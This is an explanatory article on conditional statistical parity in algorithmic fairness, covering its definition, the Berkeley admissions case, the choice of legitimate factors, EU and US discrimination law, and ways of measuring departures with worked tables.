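# Conditional statistical parity and the accuracy cost of fairness constraints

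## What conditional statistical parity requires

Conditional statistical parity is a fairness criterion for rules that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, admit a student, or detain a defendant before trial. It requires the rule to give positive decisions at equal rates across protected groups (groups defined by an attribute such as race or sex) among people who are alike in the factors that may legitimately affect the decision. If income is the only such factor, a lender may approve high earners more often than low earners, but it must approve high-earning men and high-earning women at the same rate.

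Conditional statistical parity is one of many competing definitions of fairness. A 2018 conference tutorial was titled "21 fairness definitions and their politics", and Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) observe in *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* that the number has grown since. Starting in December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of many high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that the Act does not specify how to measure it.

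A rule that must satisfy conditional statistical parity generally predicts less accurately than the best unconstrained rule. The size of the loss, and whether it is a real loss, depend on exactly how the criterion is defined.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications and records some features of each applicant, such as income, past repayments and years in the current job. A classifier is a rule that turns those features into a yes or a no. Many classifiers do this in two steps. They first estimate the probability that the person has the outcome of interest, here that the applicant will repay in full, and this estimate is the risk score. They then compare the score with a threshold, say 0.8, and approve everyone at or above it. ("Risk score" is an odd name for a probability of repaying. It fits better in criminal justice, where the outcome is a new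 offence and a positive decision means detention.)

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 applicants would repay and 200 would not. The base rate, meaning the share of people who have the outcome, is then 80%. The bank approves 700 people, of whom 660 repay and 40 default. Those 40 are false positives. Of the 300 people the bank turns away, 140 would have repaid, and they are false negatives. The error rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong, 180 in 1,000, or 18%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the bank approves, 40 of 200, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the bank refuses, 140 of 800, or 17.5%. A real bank could not calculate all these figures because, as Castelnovo and colleagues note, lenders learn who repays only among the people who got a loan.

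### The definition

Statistical parity means equal rates of positive decisions across protected groups. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, a study of pretrial detention, write it as

E[d(X) | g(X)] = E[d(X)]

X stands for the features of a person drawn at random from the population. The decision d(X) is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a rule may also produce a number in between, which is the probability of a yes. The person's protected group is g(X), E means the average, and the vertical bar means "among people with". The average of ones and zeros is the share of ones, so the left side is the approval rate in one group and the right side is the approval rate overall. The equation has to hold for every group. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives a short proof that this is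 equivalent to each group's share of the approvals matching its share of the population.

Conditional statistical parity adds one term to each side:

E[d(X) | ℓ(X), g(X)] = E[d(X) | ℓ(X)]

The function ℓ keeps the legitimate factors from a person's record and drops everything else. If income band is the only legitimate factor, ℓ(X) is the person's income band. People with the same values of the legitimate factors form a stratum. The left side is the approval rate of one group within a stratum, the right side is the rate for the whole stratum, and the two must be equal in every stratum. In Corbett-Davies and colleagues' example, conditional statistical parity requires courts to detain black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions at equal rates.

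The equation puts no limit on how far approval rates differ between strata, so a classifier can approve 90% of one income band and 5% of the next. It also leaves out the true outcome, so an auditor can check the criterion using only decisions, group membership and legitimate factors, without waiting years to see who repays. But the criterion doesn't constrain which members of each group are approved within a stratum, so a lender that drew lots within each income band would pass.

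A stratum that contains only men offers no comparison, so Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, apply the requirement only to factor values that occur in both groups. They also need several people in each stratum, so a continuous factor such as income has to be split into bands. Exact equality is rare in finite data, and Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, allow a gap of up to a tolerance ε that the user sets in advance. When the output is an amount, *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) requires only that average premiums agree across groups within a stratum, while Ghassemi and colleagues require the whole distribution of outputs to agree. For yes-or-no decisions, the two requirements are equivalent.

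### Two tables

A group's overall rate is a weighted average of its rates in the strata, with weights equal to the share of the group in each stratum. Two groups with the same rate in every stratum can therefore have different overall rates if their weights differ. Groups with different rates within strata can also have the same overall rate if their weights offset those differences.

*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a hypothetical university with two programmes, 1,000 female applicants and 1,000 male applicants. One of the programmes, medicine, is harder to get into, and most of the women apply to it.

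| Programme | Women applying | Women admitted | Men applying | Men admitted | Admission rate, each sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 160 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Computer science | 200 | 80 | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| Both | 1,000 | 240 (24%) | 1,000 | 360 (36%) | |

With programme as the legitimate factor, the university satisfies conditional statistical parity exactly. It misses statistical parity by 12 points.

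The loan example of Ghassemi and colleagues runs the other way.

| Income | Share of male applicants | Men approved | Share of female applicants | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Low | 60% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

For men the weighted average approval rate is 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 50%, and for women it is 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 50%, so statistical parity holds. But men's approval rate is 20 points higher at every income level, and the overall rates are equal only because a far larger share of women have high incomes. If applicants within an income level are equally creditworthy, the lender appears to discriminate against women, and an audit of the overall rates would miss it.

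So neither form of parity implies the other. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, make the same point and add that exact cancellation, as in the loan table, is rare in practice. When the legitimate factors have the same distribution in both groups, however, equal rates within strata do give equal rates overall, because the weights are equal.

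Conditional statistical parity can therefore be a stricter test than statistical parity. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* presents it as a relaxation, which is true in the admissions table but not in the loan table. Suppose the lender closed the gap at each level by moving both sexes to the midpoint (70%, 50% and 30%). Men's overall approval rate would fall to 40% and women's would rise to 60%, opening a 20-point gap where none existed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, unlike the other definitions they consider, this one need not reduce disparities between groups.

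### Berkeley, 1973

The best-known real case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined 12,763 applications for fall 1973, from 8,442 men and 4,321 women. Berkeley had admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. If it had admitted both sexes at the same rate, 277 more women would have got in, a shortfall far too large for chance to explain.

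Because departments made the admission decisions, Bickel and colleagues looked for the ones responsible for the disparity. Of the 85 departments where a comparison was possible, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, 26 fewer in total, and six admitted significantly fewer men, 64 fewer in total. Among 85 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about four significant results. They then multiplied each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who had applied there and added up the results. This gave 1,433 expected women, and Berkeley admitted 1,493, 60 more than expected.

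The shortfall of 277 women arose because men and women applied to different departments, and the departments that drew many women tended to be harder to get into. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants in English but 2% in mechanical engineering. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data vanishes or reverses within the parts. The six largest departments show it clearly. Their figures appear in the textbook *Statistics* by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, from which the University of Pennsylvania takes a worked example.

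| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

If each sex had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as all applicants together, the overall admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of that four-point difference comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. Conditional statistical parity holds to within a few points in departments B to F but clearly fails in A, to the disadvantage of men.

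A campus total can hide such failures. Bickel and colleagues illustrated this with two invented departments. The first has 400 male and 200 female applicants and admits 250 men and 50 women, 50 fewer women than equal admission rates would give. The second has 150 male and 450 female applicants and admits 200 women and no men, 50 more women than equal rates would give. These differences cancel in the campus total even though both departments are grossly biased, so the definition requires equality in every stratum.

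Their conclusion that Berkeley had not discriminated against women also assumes that male and female applicants within each discipline were equally qualified. They called this assumption clearly false in its most extensive sense, since schooling had prepared fewer women for mathematical fields. They argued that the disadvantage arose earlier, as upbringing and education steered women towards crowded and poorly funded subjects. The statistics cannot settle whether department should then count as a legitimate factor. Retellings often mention a lawsuit against Berkeley over these figures, but *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) describes a search for the court's opinion, which found that no such case existed.

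### Limiting cases and neighbouring criteria

The criterion's requirements depend on which factors ℓ includes. If ℓ includes none, everyone is in a single stratum and the equation reduces to statistical parity.

If the conditioning factors include every feature, even the protected attribute, each stratum contains only one group, so every classifier passes trivially. If they include every feature except the protected attribute, people in the same stratum differ only in that attribute, so any classifier that does not use it passes. This condition is fairness through unawareness, and it constrains very little, because a classifier can drop race and keep the postal code. Ritov and colleagues describe the requirement as vacuous once the factors include proxies, meaning features that largely reveal the protected attribute.

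Adding a factor does not always loosen the constraint. In the two tables, adding programme turned a failure into a pass, but adding income turned a pass into a failure.

When the factor is the true outcome, conditional statistical parity becomes equalized odds. Approval rates must be equal across groups both among people who would repay and among people who would not, so every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Ritov and colleagues include this case because they allow conditioning on any variable. The definition of Corbett-Davies and colleagues excludes it because ℓ selects from the features on record at the time of the decision, when the true outcome is not yet known.

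Two other common criteria are predictive equality and calibration. Predictive equality requires equal false positive rates across groups but does not constrain false negative rates. Calibration applies to risk scores rather than decisions. It requires that, among people with the same score, an equal share of each group turns out to have the outcome.

A classifier that approves exactly the people who would repay has false positive and false negative rates of zero in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it satisfies statistical parity only if the groups have equal base rates of repayment. Ritov and colleagues illustrate this with cannabis charges. Even if police charged all users and nobody else, charge rates would differ by race wherever rates of use did. Likewise, the perfect classifier satisfies conditional statistical parity only if base rates are equal across groups within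 every stratum. If they differ in any stratum, a lender must make some wrong decisions to satisfy the criterion, even if it can foresee every outcome.

### Origin and names

Before 2011, researchers who built non-discriminatory classifiers aimed for equal overall acceptance rates. Žliobaitė and colleagues objected that this could cause reverse discrimination. In the Adult dataset, a standard collection of income records, women worked 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4, so a classifier that equalized pay between the sexes would assign men less pay than women for the same hours. The difference in hours could hardly justify the whole pay gap in that data, however, since women worked 14% less and earned 64% less. Žliobaitė and colleagues proposed allowing the part of a gap that an "explanatory attribute" accounts for and removing the rest. They left the choice of attribute to law or to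 domain experts.

Their version, conditional non-discrimination, was stricter than the later definition. It required equal rates within each stratum and also set the common rate to the average of the past rates for men and women. The second requirement was meant to stop past discrimination from carrying over. If past committees marked women down and most applicants to medicine are women, the records will make medicine look more selective than it is. A classifier could learn that low rate and apply it to both sexes, turning discrimination by sex into discrimination by programme. Such a classifier would still satisfy conditional statistical parity, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues published six years later, because that definition compares groups within a stratum and does not constrain the stratum's overall rate.

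Corbett-Davies and colleagues cited the earlier work by Kamiran and co-workers, whom *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) also credits with the first definition. Researchers have not agreed on a name since. "Conditional demographic parity" is now at least as common as "conditional statistical parity", because many authors say demographic parity for statistical parity. Ghassemi and colleagues, Castelnovo and colleagues and Grazioso and colleagues all use it. Ritov and colleagues write "conditional parity" for their broader notion, and some papers use "conditional group fairness". *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) lists "unawareness" as a synonym, which makes sense only when the legitimate factors include every feature except the protected one. These factors are also called explanatory attributes, permitted variables, control variables and, confusingly, "discriminatory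 attributes", by which Ritov and colleagues mean the attributes a decision-maker is allowed to discriminate on.

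## Which factors count as legitimate

The equation for conditional statistical parity does not specify which factors belong in ℓ. *The Fairness Field Guide* counts a factor as legitimate if ethics, law or both can justify it, which leaves the decision to ethical and legal judgment. Žliobaitė and colleagues had already conceded in 2011 that there is generally no objective truth about which attribute explains a gap.

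The choice of legitimate factors matters because any rule that depends only on them satisfies conditional statistical parity. Such a rule treats people with the same values of those factors alike. If income counts as legitimate, a bank can approve everyone who earns above 50,000 and nobody below, even if income barely predicts repayment in its data.

The bank could even name the risk score as its only legitimate factor. The unconstrained classifier approves everyone at or above the threshold, so its decisions depend only on the score, and it satisfies conditional statistical parity exactly with no loss of accuracy. If the bank names no legitimate factors, the criterion becomes statistical parity, and the classifier loses whatever accuracy that requires.

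### A factor that stands in for the group

Žliobaitė and colleagues thought that working hours might be an appropriate reason for men and women to earn different salaries. They doubted that relationship status could be, because "husband" and "wife" nearly identify a person's sex. The Adult dataset of income records uses these values. If a classifier conditions on them, the stratum of husbands holds almost only men and the stratum of wives almost only women, so neither allows a comparison between the sexes. The classifier could predict a high income for 60% of the husbands and 10% of the wives and still satisfy conditional statistical parity. *The Fairness Field Guide* nevertheless gives relationship status as a possible legitimate feature for predicting who earns more than $50,000. Its suitability depends largely on how it is coded, since a stratum of married people would contain both sexes.

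A postal code can reveal race where neighbourhoods are segregated, but Žliobaitė and colleagues note that it also carries information about property prices, which matter for a loan. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) describe the dilemma this creates for auditors in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. Leaving out a factor that lenders properly use can make a fair lender look discriminatory, which is called omitted-variable bias. Including a proxy hides part of the discrimination, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres named included-variable bias. Ayres proposed including doubtful factors but capping their weight at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues reply that any particular cap is hard to determine and defend in practice.

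### A factor shaped by earlier discrimination

Tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend commonly use the number of past arrests, according to the survey *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020). But that number depends on policing as well as conduct. Suppose two groups offend equally often, but police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, so that 40% of offences there lead to an arrest, compared with 20% elsewhere. People who have committed ten offences will then average four arrests in the heavily policed group and two in the other. A court that detains everyone with three or more arrests satisfies conditional statistical parity with arrests as the factor, but it detains far more people from the heavily policed group for the same conduct.

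Makhlouf and colleagues describe a similar distortion in child-protection screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Callers report non-white families to the abuse hotline at a much higher rate than white families. Reported families face closer scrutiny and more requirements, so they are more likely to fail one. That failure then seems to confirm the prediction. An auditor who treats past referrals as a legitimate factor is treating the callers' bias as a real difference between families.

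### A list so long that nothing is constrained

Conditioning on ten yes-or-no factors divides people into 1,024 strata, so 2,000 applicants would average about two per stratum. Many strata will contain members of only one group, and the rest will be too small to distinguish a real gap from chance. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) illustrates the problem with income and height: it is much harder to find people who share both than people who share one. It concludes that conditional statistical parity best suits decisions in which people's claims depend on exactly one measurable attribute, but few lending or hiring decisions meet that condition.

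Long lists of legitimate factors cause problems even in very large datasets, because many weak proxies together can reveal a person's group when none of them does so alone. Jung and colleagues examined 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. The usual regression test for discrimination controls for every recorded covariate. They instead used all the recorded information, including race, to estimate each person's probability of carrying a weapon, and then controlled for that probability alone. Officers searched black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians who were equally likely to be armed, and the gaps were substantially larger than the usual regression had shown.

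This method amounts to a test of conditional parity with the risk score as the single factor. It lets each feature count only as far as it predicts the outcome, which answers Ayres's concern about how much weight each feature gets. However, it needs a clear, measurable objective and a sound estimate of risk. Police learn whether someone is armed only by searching them, so the estimate is based on the people officers chose to search. Jung and colleagues tested how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to overturn their result, and found that the disparities remained even with substantial ones.

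### Choosing the factors in order to pass

The term redlining comes from American lenders' past practice of denying mortgages to borrowers from minority neighbourhoods. Suppose a lender has 1,000 white and 1,000 black applicants. Four-fifths of the white applicants live in the north of the city, and four-fifths of the black applicants live in the south. The lender approves 60% of applications from the north and 20% from the south, regardless of race, so it approves 52% of white applicants and 28% of black applicants. If neighbourhood counts as a legitimate factor, the racial gap in approval rates is zero within each neighbourhood. Jung and colleagues remark that an analysis that controls for neighbourhood hides the mechanism by which the lender discriminates.

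The table for the hypothetical university whose women mostly applied to medicine has the same form. The two cases differ in why one stratum has a lower rate than the other, but the criterion does not depend on the reason.

A company does not have to plan the evasion in advance. With ten candidate factors, it can test all 1,023 non-empty lists and report one that closes the gap. It can also move the boundaries of income bands or age groups. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) names this kind of practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The paper demonstrates two forms on real data. One is adding or dropping protected attributes under a fixed metric, and the other is searching for a metric that gives the desired verdict.

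Scientists have two main defences against p-hacking. One is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests so that a chance finding is less likely to pass as real. This helps a company that wants to find no discrimination, because a stricter significance level makes every gap harder to detect. The other defence is to register the analysis before running it and to publish the result, whatever it is. For conditional statistical parity, that means fixing the factors and their bands before anyone has seen the decisions.

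### The causal reading

Another way to judge a factor is to ask how the groups came to differ on it. In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it influences. For Berkeley, one arrow runs from sex to department and another from department to admission. If committees marked women down, a third would run directly from sex to admission. Comparing men and women within departments removes the effect of the path through department and leaves only the direct effect. On the causal reading, this comparison is acceptable only if the path through department is itself fair. Bickel and colleagues raised a doubt about that path when they wrote that schooling and upbringing steered women towards crowded subjects.

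The same reasoning explains the problem with treating arrests as a legitimate factor. Race affects patrol patterns, which affect arrests, which affect detention, and most people would object to the effect of patrol patterns on arrests. The values "husband" and "wife" mostly restate a person's sex, so there is hardly any causal path between the attribute and the factor.

A postal code can lie on two causal paths from race to a lending decision. Race influences where people live, which influences the value of the house that secures the loan, and a lender might defend using that value. The lender could also use the neighbourhood merely as a proxy for race. Under conditional statistical parity, the postal code is either a legitimate factor or not, whereas a causal method can in principle keep the effect that runs through house values and remove the effect of using the postal code as a proxy.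 A causal method can also distinguish the redlining lender from the university, although their tables look alike.

Causal diagrams also show when conditioning creates a gap without any discrimination. Suppose 100 men and 100 women consider applying to a physics department, and half of each group is well prepared. The department admits 60% of well-prepared applicants and 20% of the others, regardless of sex. All the men and all 50 well-prepared women apply, but only ten of the other women do, because the rest feel discouraged. The department admits 40 of the 100 men (40%) and 32 of the 60 women (53%). Conditional statistical parity fails by 13 points although the committee treated equally prepared applicants equally. Preparation affected both who applied and who was admitted, so conditioning on the department without measuring preparation produced the gap. The same mechanism could explain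 why Berkeley's department A, to which few women applied, admitted women at a higher rate than men.

The causal reading needs assumptions that the other approach avoids. Someone has to decide which variables affect which, and several causal diagrams can fit the same data. Someone also has to measure the common causes, such as preparation, or argue that there are none.

It must also make sense to ask what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group. American judges do ask this. Ritov and colleagues cite a 1996 employment case in which the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. They observe that everything else could not stay the same, because a change of race or sex would alter other parts of the person's life. Jung and colleagues think the causal effect of such traits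 is difficult, perhaps impossible, to define rigorously.

Even a correct causal diagram doesn't determine which paths are fair, but it lets people debate specific paths rather than whether "department" or "postal code" sounds legitimate.

### European law and conditional demographic disparity

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Refusing to hire women is direct discrimination. Hiring only people taller than 180 cm puts women at a particular disadvantage, so it is indirect discrimination unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by proportionate and necessary means.

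Courts judge the disadvantage case by case, often without statistics. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) found two kinds of comparison in the case law, which they describe in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*. One is ordinary statistical parity. The other is what they call negative dominance, under which a rule is suspect only if the protected group makes up most of the people it harms.

Negative dominance works tolerably for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 100 white and 10 black employees that harms all ten black employees. The company could pass the test by also harming ten white employees, whereas statistical parity would require it to harm all 100. A company could also split women into black, white and Asian women so that no subgroup made up a majority of those harmed.

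They therefore proposed conditional demographic disparity as a standard form of evidence. It compares the protected group's share of refusals with its share of approvals within each stratum, and there is a disparity if the share of refusals is larger. If the two shares are equal, the group is approved at the same rate as everyone else, so zero disparity in every stratum is conditional statistical parity. In Berkeley's six largest departments, women made up 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the admitted ones. After weighting by department, the figures were 40% and 42%.

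Wachter and colleagues meant this to measure the size of a disparity, not to determine whether a system passes. Courts would decide which factors to condition on and how large a disparity is legally acceptable. Wachter and colleagues argue that these choices would lack democratic legitimacy if developers made them in code. They also warn against searching every combination of attributes for a violation, because even an unbiased system will show some by chance.

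The proposal has a weakness in when it applies the factors. In an indirect discrimination case, the claimant first shows a disadvantage, and the defendant then has to justify the rule. If the court conditions on department at the first stage, any disadvantage that arises through department disappears from the figures, and the university never has to justify its allocation of places. Reporting the unconditional figures beside the conditional ones, as Wachter and colleagues do for Berkeley, keeps the disadvantage visible.

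Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, trained classifiers on three public datasets under statistical parity constraints of increasing strength. They scored the results on both statistical parity and conditional statistical parity, with 1 as perfect fairness. For race in law school admissions, with grades as the factor, a moderate constraint raised the statistical parity score from 0.51 to 0.79 and the conditional score from 0.61 to 0.71. Stronger constraints raised the statistical parity score further but lowered the conditional score. For sex among defendants, with prior convictions as the factor, the constraint raised the statistical parity score from 0.79 to 0.82 and lowered the conditional score from 0.83 to 0.58. They conclude that a decision maker sometimes cannot satisfy both measures and must justify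 a choice. Someone who thinks grades deserve weight would condition on them, while someone who thinks they mainly reflect historical inequality would choose statistical parity.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues had no legal or subject experts to nominate the factors and say that they chose them arbitrarily. Their experiments therefore show how the arithmetic behaves, but not whether a court would accept the factors. They also read the difference between the two scores as the part of the disparity that the factor explains, which is unsafe because the scores can differ even without conditioning on any factor. Suppose a lender approves 90 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women. The ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.89. Women make up 47% of approved applicants and 67% of refused ones, a ratio of 0.71.

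### Disparate impact in the United States

The American counterpart to indirect discrimination is disparate impact, which grew out of the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power had required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with performance in the jobs, so the requirement was unlawful whatever the company's motive.

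Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, a plaintiff must first show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with a less discriminatory effect.

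Business necessity plays the role that legitimacy plays in conditional statistical parity, and the employer must prove it. Jung and colleagues quote Ayres on controlling for diplomas in *Griggs*. Doing so would probably shrink the racial gap, but the smaller gap would not support the company's case, because the diploma requirement was the practice being challenged.

Courts can disagree about the same factor. Žliobaitė and colleagues describe a large consultancy that turned down job candidates with criminal records, which correlated with race. By their account, a court held that convictions were not relevant to pre-screening and that the practice was discriminatory. In 2013 a US federal judge rejected the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's case against the company Freeman over its criminal-background and credit checks, finding that the agency lacked the facts to support it.

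On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. It revoked earlier presidential actions that recognised disparate impact liability and told federal agencies to stop enforcing the doctrine and remove it from their regulations. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. As of late 2026, Title VII and *Griggs* still stand, as does a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that allows disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

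Employees and tenants can therefore still sue, and some states, including Illinois and California, have broader laws. The order matters more under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. Private people cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so nobody else can enforce the doctrine there when federal agencies stop.

### Using group membership in the decision

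The most direct way to equalise approval rates within a stratum is to set a different threshold for each group. But then a man may be refused with a score that would have got a woman approved, and in the United States this risks a claim of disparate treatment, meaning intentional discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city fire department had declined to promote white firefighters after a test that black and Hispanic candidates failed disproportionately, because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful disparate treatment. Public bodies are also bound by the Constitution's equal protection clause, which the Court relied on, along with Title VI, when it struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023. An institution can therefore break the law either by leaving a disparity in place or by using group membership to correct it.

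European law is stricter in one respect. A defendant can generally justify indirect discrimination but not direct discrimination, so Weerts and Binns (2024) conclude in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that deploying a directly discriminatory algorithm will usually be unlawful in itself. Real differences between groups are no defence. EU insurers could set prices by sex using actuarial data until a European Court of Justice ruling ended the practice in 2012.

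Deleting the protected attribute doesn't remove the risk of unlawful discrimination. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) explains that British courts, like EU courts, treat a feature that corresponds exactly to the attribute as if it were the attribute. Pregnancy counts as sex under this rule, as did a statutory retirement age that differed between men and women. The rule doesn't cover a postal code, which only correlates with race, but using one raises a question of indirect discrimination.

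Sargeant and Magnusson also point out that British law has no general ban on considering protected attributes, though computer scientists commonly believe that a lawful model must not take them as inputs. Direct discrimination requires less favourable treatment because of the attribute, so a model that uses it to predict more accurately, without treating anyone in the group worse, may be lawful. For example, Jung and colleagues note that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. But correcting the score in women's favour leaves men worse off relative to women, and Sargeant and Magnusson found no British legal guidance on using protected attributes in automated decisions.

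## Measuring departures from the requirement

Exact parity almost never occurs in real data, because even a lender that treats both groups alike will approve them at slightly different rates in most strata by chance. An auditor therefore measures how far a classifier departs from parity. Each stratum has its own gap in approval rates, and how the auditor combines these gaps can determine which of two classifiers looks fairer.

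### From many gaps to one number

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, take a weighted average:

average gap = Σ P(ℓ) × |r₁(ℓ) − r₀(ℓ)|

Here r₁(ℓ) and r₀(ℓ) are the approval rates of the two groups in stratum ℓ, P(ℓ) is the share of people in that stratum, and the sum runs over the strata. The absolute values prevent a gap in favour of men in one stratum from offsetting a gap in favour of women in another. The average is zero only if conditional statistical parity holds exactly.

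A stricter auditor would report the largest gap in any stratum. Another option is to divide the lowest approval rate of any group in a stratum by the highest, as Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021) do in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*. This ratio also works for many groups at once, such as every combination of race and sex. With several strata, the auditor can report the smallest ratio. American employment regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which such a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact.

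Suppose two classifiers, A and B, decide on the same loan applicants.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Low income (80% of applicants): men, women approved | 20%, 18% | 20%, 12% |
| High income (20% of applicants): men, women approved | 90%, 78% | 90%, 86% |
| Weighted average gap | 4.0 points | 7.2 points |
| Largest gap | 12 points | 8 points |
| Smallest ratio of approval rates | 0.87 | 0.60 |

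A does better on the average gap, because its big gap affects only a fifth of the applicants. B does better on the largest gap. A does much better on the ratio, because an 8-point gap is large when the approval rate is only 20%. A would pass the four-fifths rule and B would fail it.

The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. Classifier A refuses 22% of high-earning women and 10% of high-earning men. Measured on refusals, the smallest ratio is 0.45 for A and 0.71 for B, so B now looks better. The difference between two groups' rates is the same size either way. Ratios are most extreme when rates are low. In a model that predicts who passes the bar exam, Ghosh and colleagues found false negative rates from 0.2% for Asian women to 6.5% for black men, a ratio of about 0.04 but a difference of only six percentage points.

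The average gap also depends on how the strata are weighted. Ghassemi and colleagues compare population weights with two alternatives. One gives every stratum the same weight, which would reverse the ranking in the table (7 points for A, 6 for B). The other weights each stratum by the average of its share in the two groups, so that the larger group does not dominate. Suppose 1,000 women and 100 men apply for loans, and 90% of the women have high incomes while 90% of the men have low incomes. The lender approves high-earning men and women at the same rate, but its approval rate for low earners is 20 points lower for men than for women. The average gap is 3.5 points with population weights, although 90% of the men face a gap of 20 points. With the averaged shares, it is 10 points.

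### The explained and the unexplained part

An auditor may also want to know how much of an overall gap the legitimate factor explains. Žliobaitė and colleagues address this with a second version of their university example, in which applicants choose programmes as before but both programmes favour men.

| Programme | Women applying | Women admitted | Men applying | Men admitted | Reference rate |
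|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 120 (15%) | 200 | 50 (25%) | 20% |
| Computer science | 200 | 70 (35%) | 800 | 360 (45%) | 40% |
| Both | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 1,000 | 410 (41%) | |

The overall gap is 22 points. To split it, they ask what the gap would be if each programme admitted both sexes at a common reference rate:

explained gap = Σ (mᵢ − wᵢ) × rᵢ

Here mᵢ is the share of men who apply to programme i, wᵢ is the share of women who do, and rᵢ is the reference rate, the plain average of the men's and women's admission rates in that programme. In the example, the explained part of the gap is (0.2 − 0.8) × 20 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40 = 12 points. The other 10 points are unexplained, and Žliobaitė and colleagues call them bad discrimination.

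The obvious alternative to the plain average is each programme's actual admission rate, but medicine's 17% already includes the university's bias against women, who make up four-fifths of medicine's applicants. Using the actual rates, 17% in medicine and 43% in computer science, would raise the explained part to 15.6 points and cut the unexplained part to 6.4.

The plain average comes from a simple model of bias. A committee scores each applicant on merit, adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts the same amount for women, and admits everyone above a threshold. The bias changes the outcome only for people near the threshold. If the men and women in a programme are equally able, it lifts some fraction of the men over the threshold and pushes roughly the same fraction of the women below it, so the unbiased rate lies roughly midway between the two observed rates.

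This model suits a lender that approves everyone who qualifies, but it fits a university with a fixed number of places less well. At the reference rates, medicine would have to admit 200 people instead of 170, and computer science 400 instead of 430. Žliobaitė and colleagues accept that fixing the number of admissions may be more reasonable in such cases.

With a little algebra, the unexplained part turns out to be an average too:

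unexplained gap = Σ ½(mᵢ + wᵢ) × (men's rate − women's rate in programme i)

These are the averaged shares that Ghassemi and colleagues consider, but the gaps keep their signs, so opposite biases in two programmes can cancel. An unexplained gap of zero therefore does not prove conditional statistical parity. The explained part can also be negative. In the loan table where men and women had the same overall approval rate but men's rate was 20 points higher at every income level, the explained part is −20 points and the unexplained part is +20.

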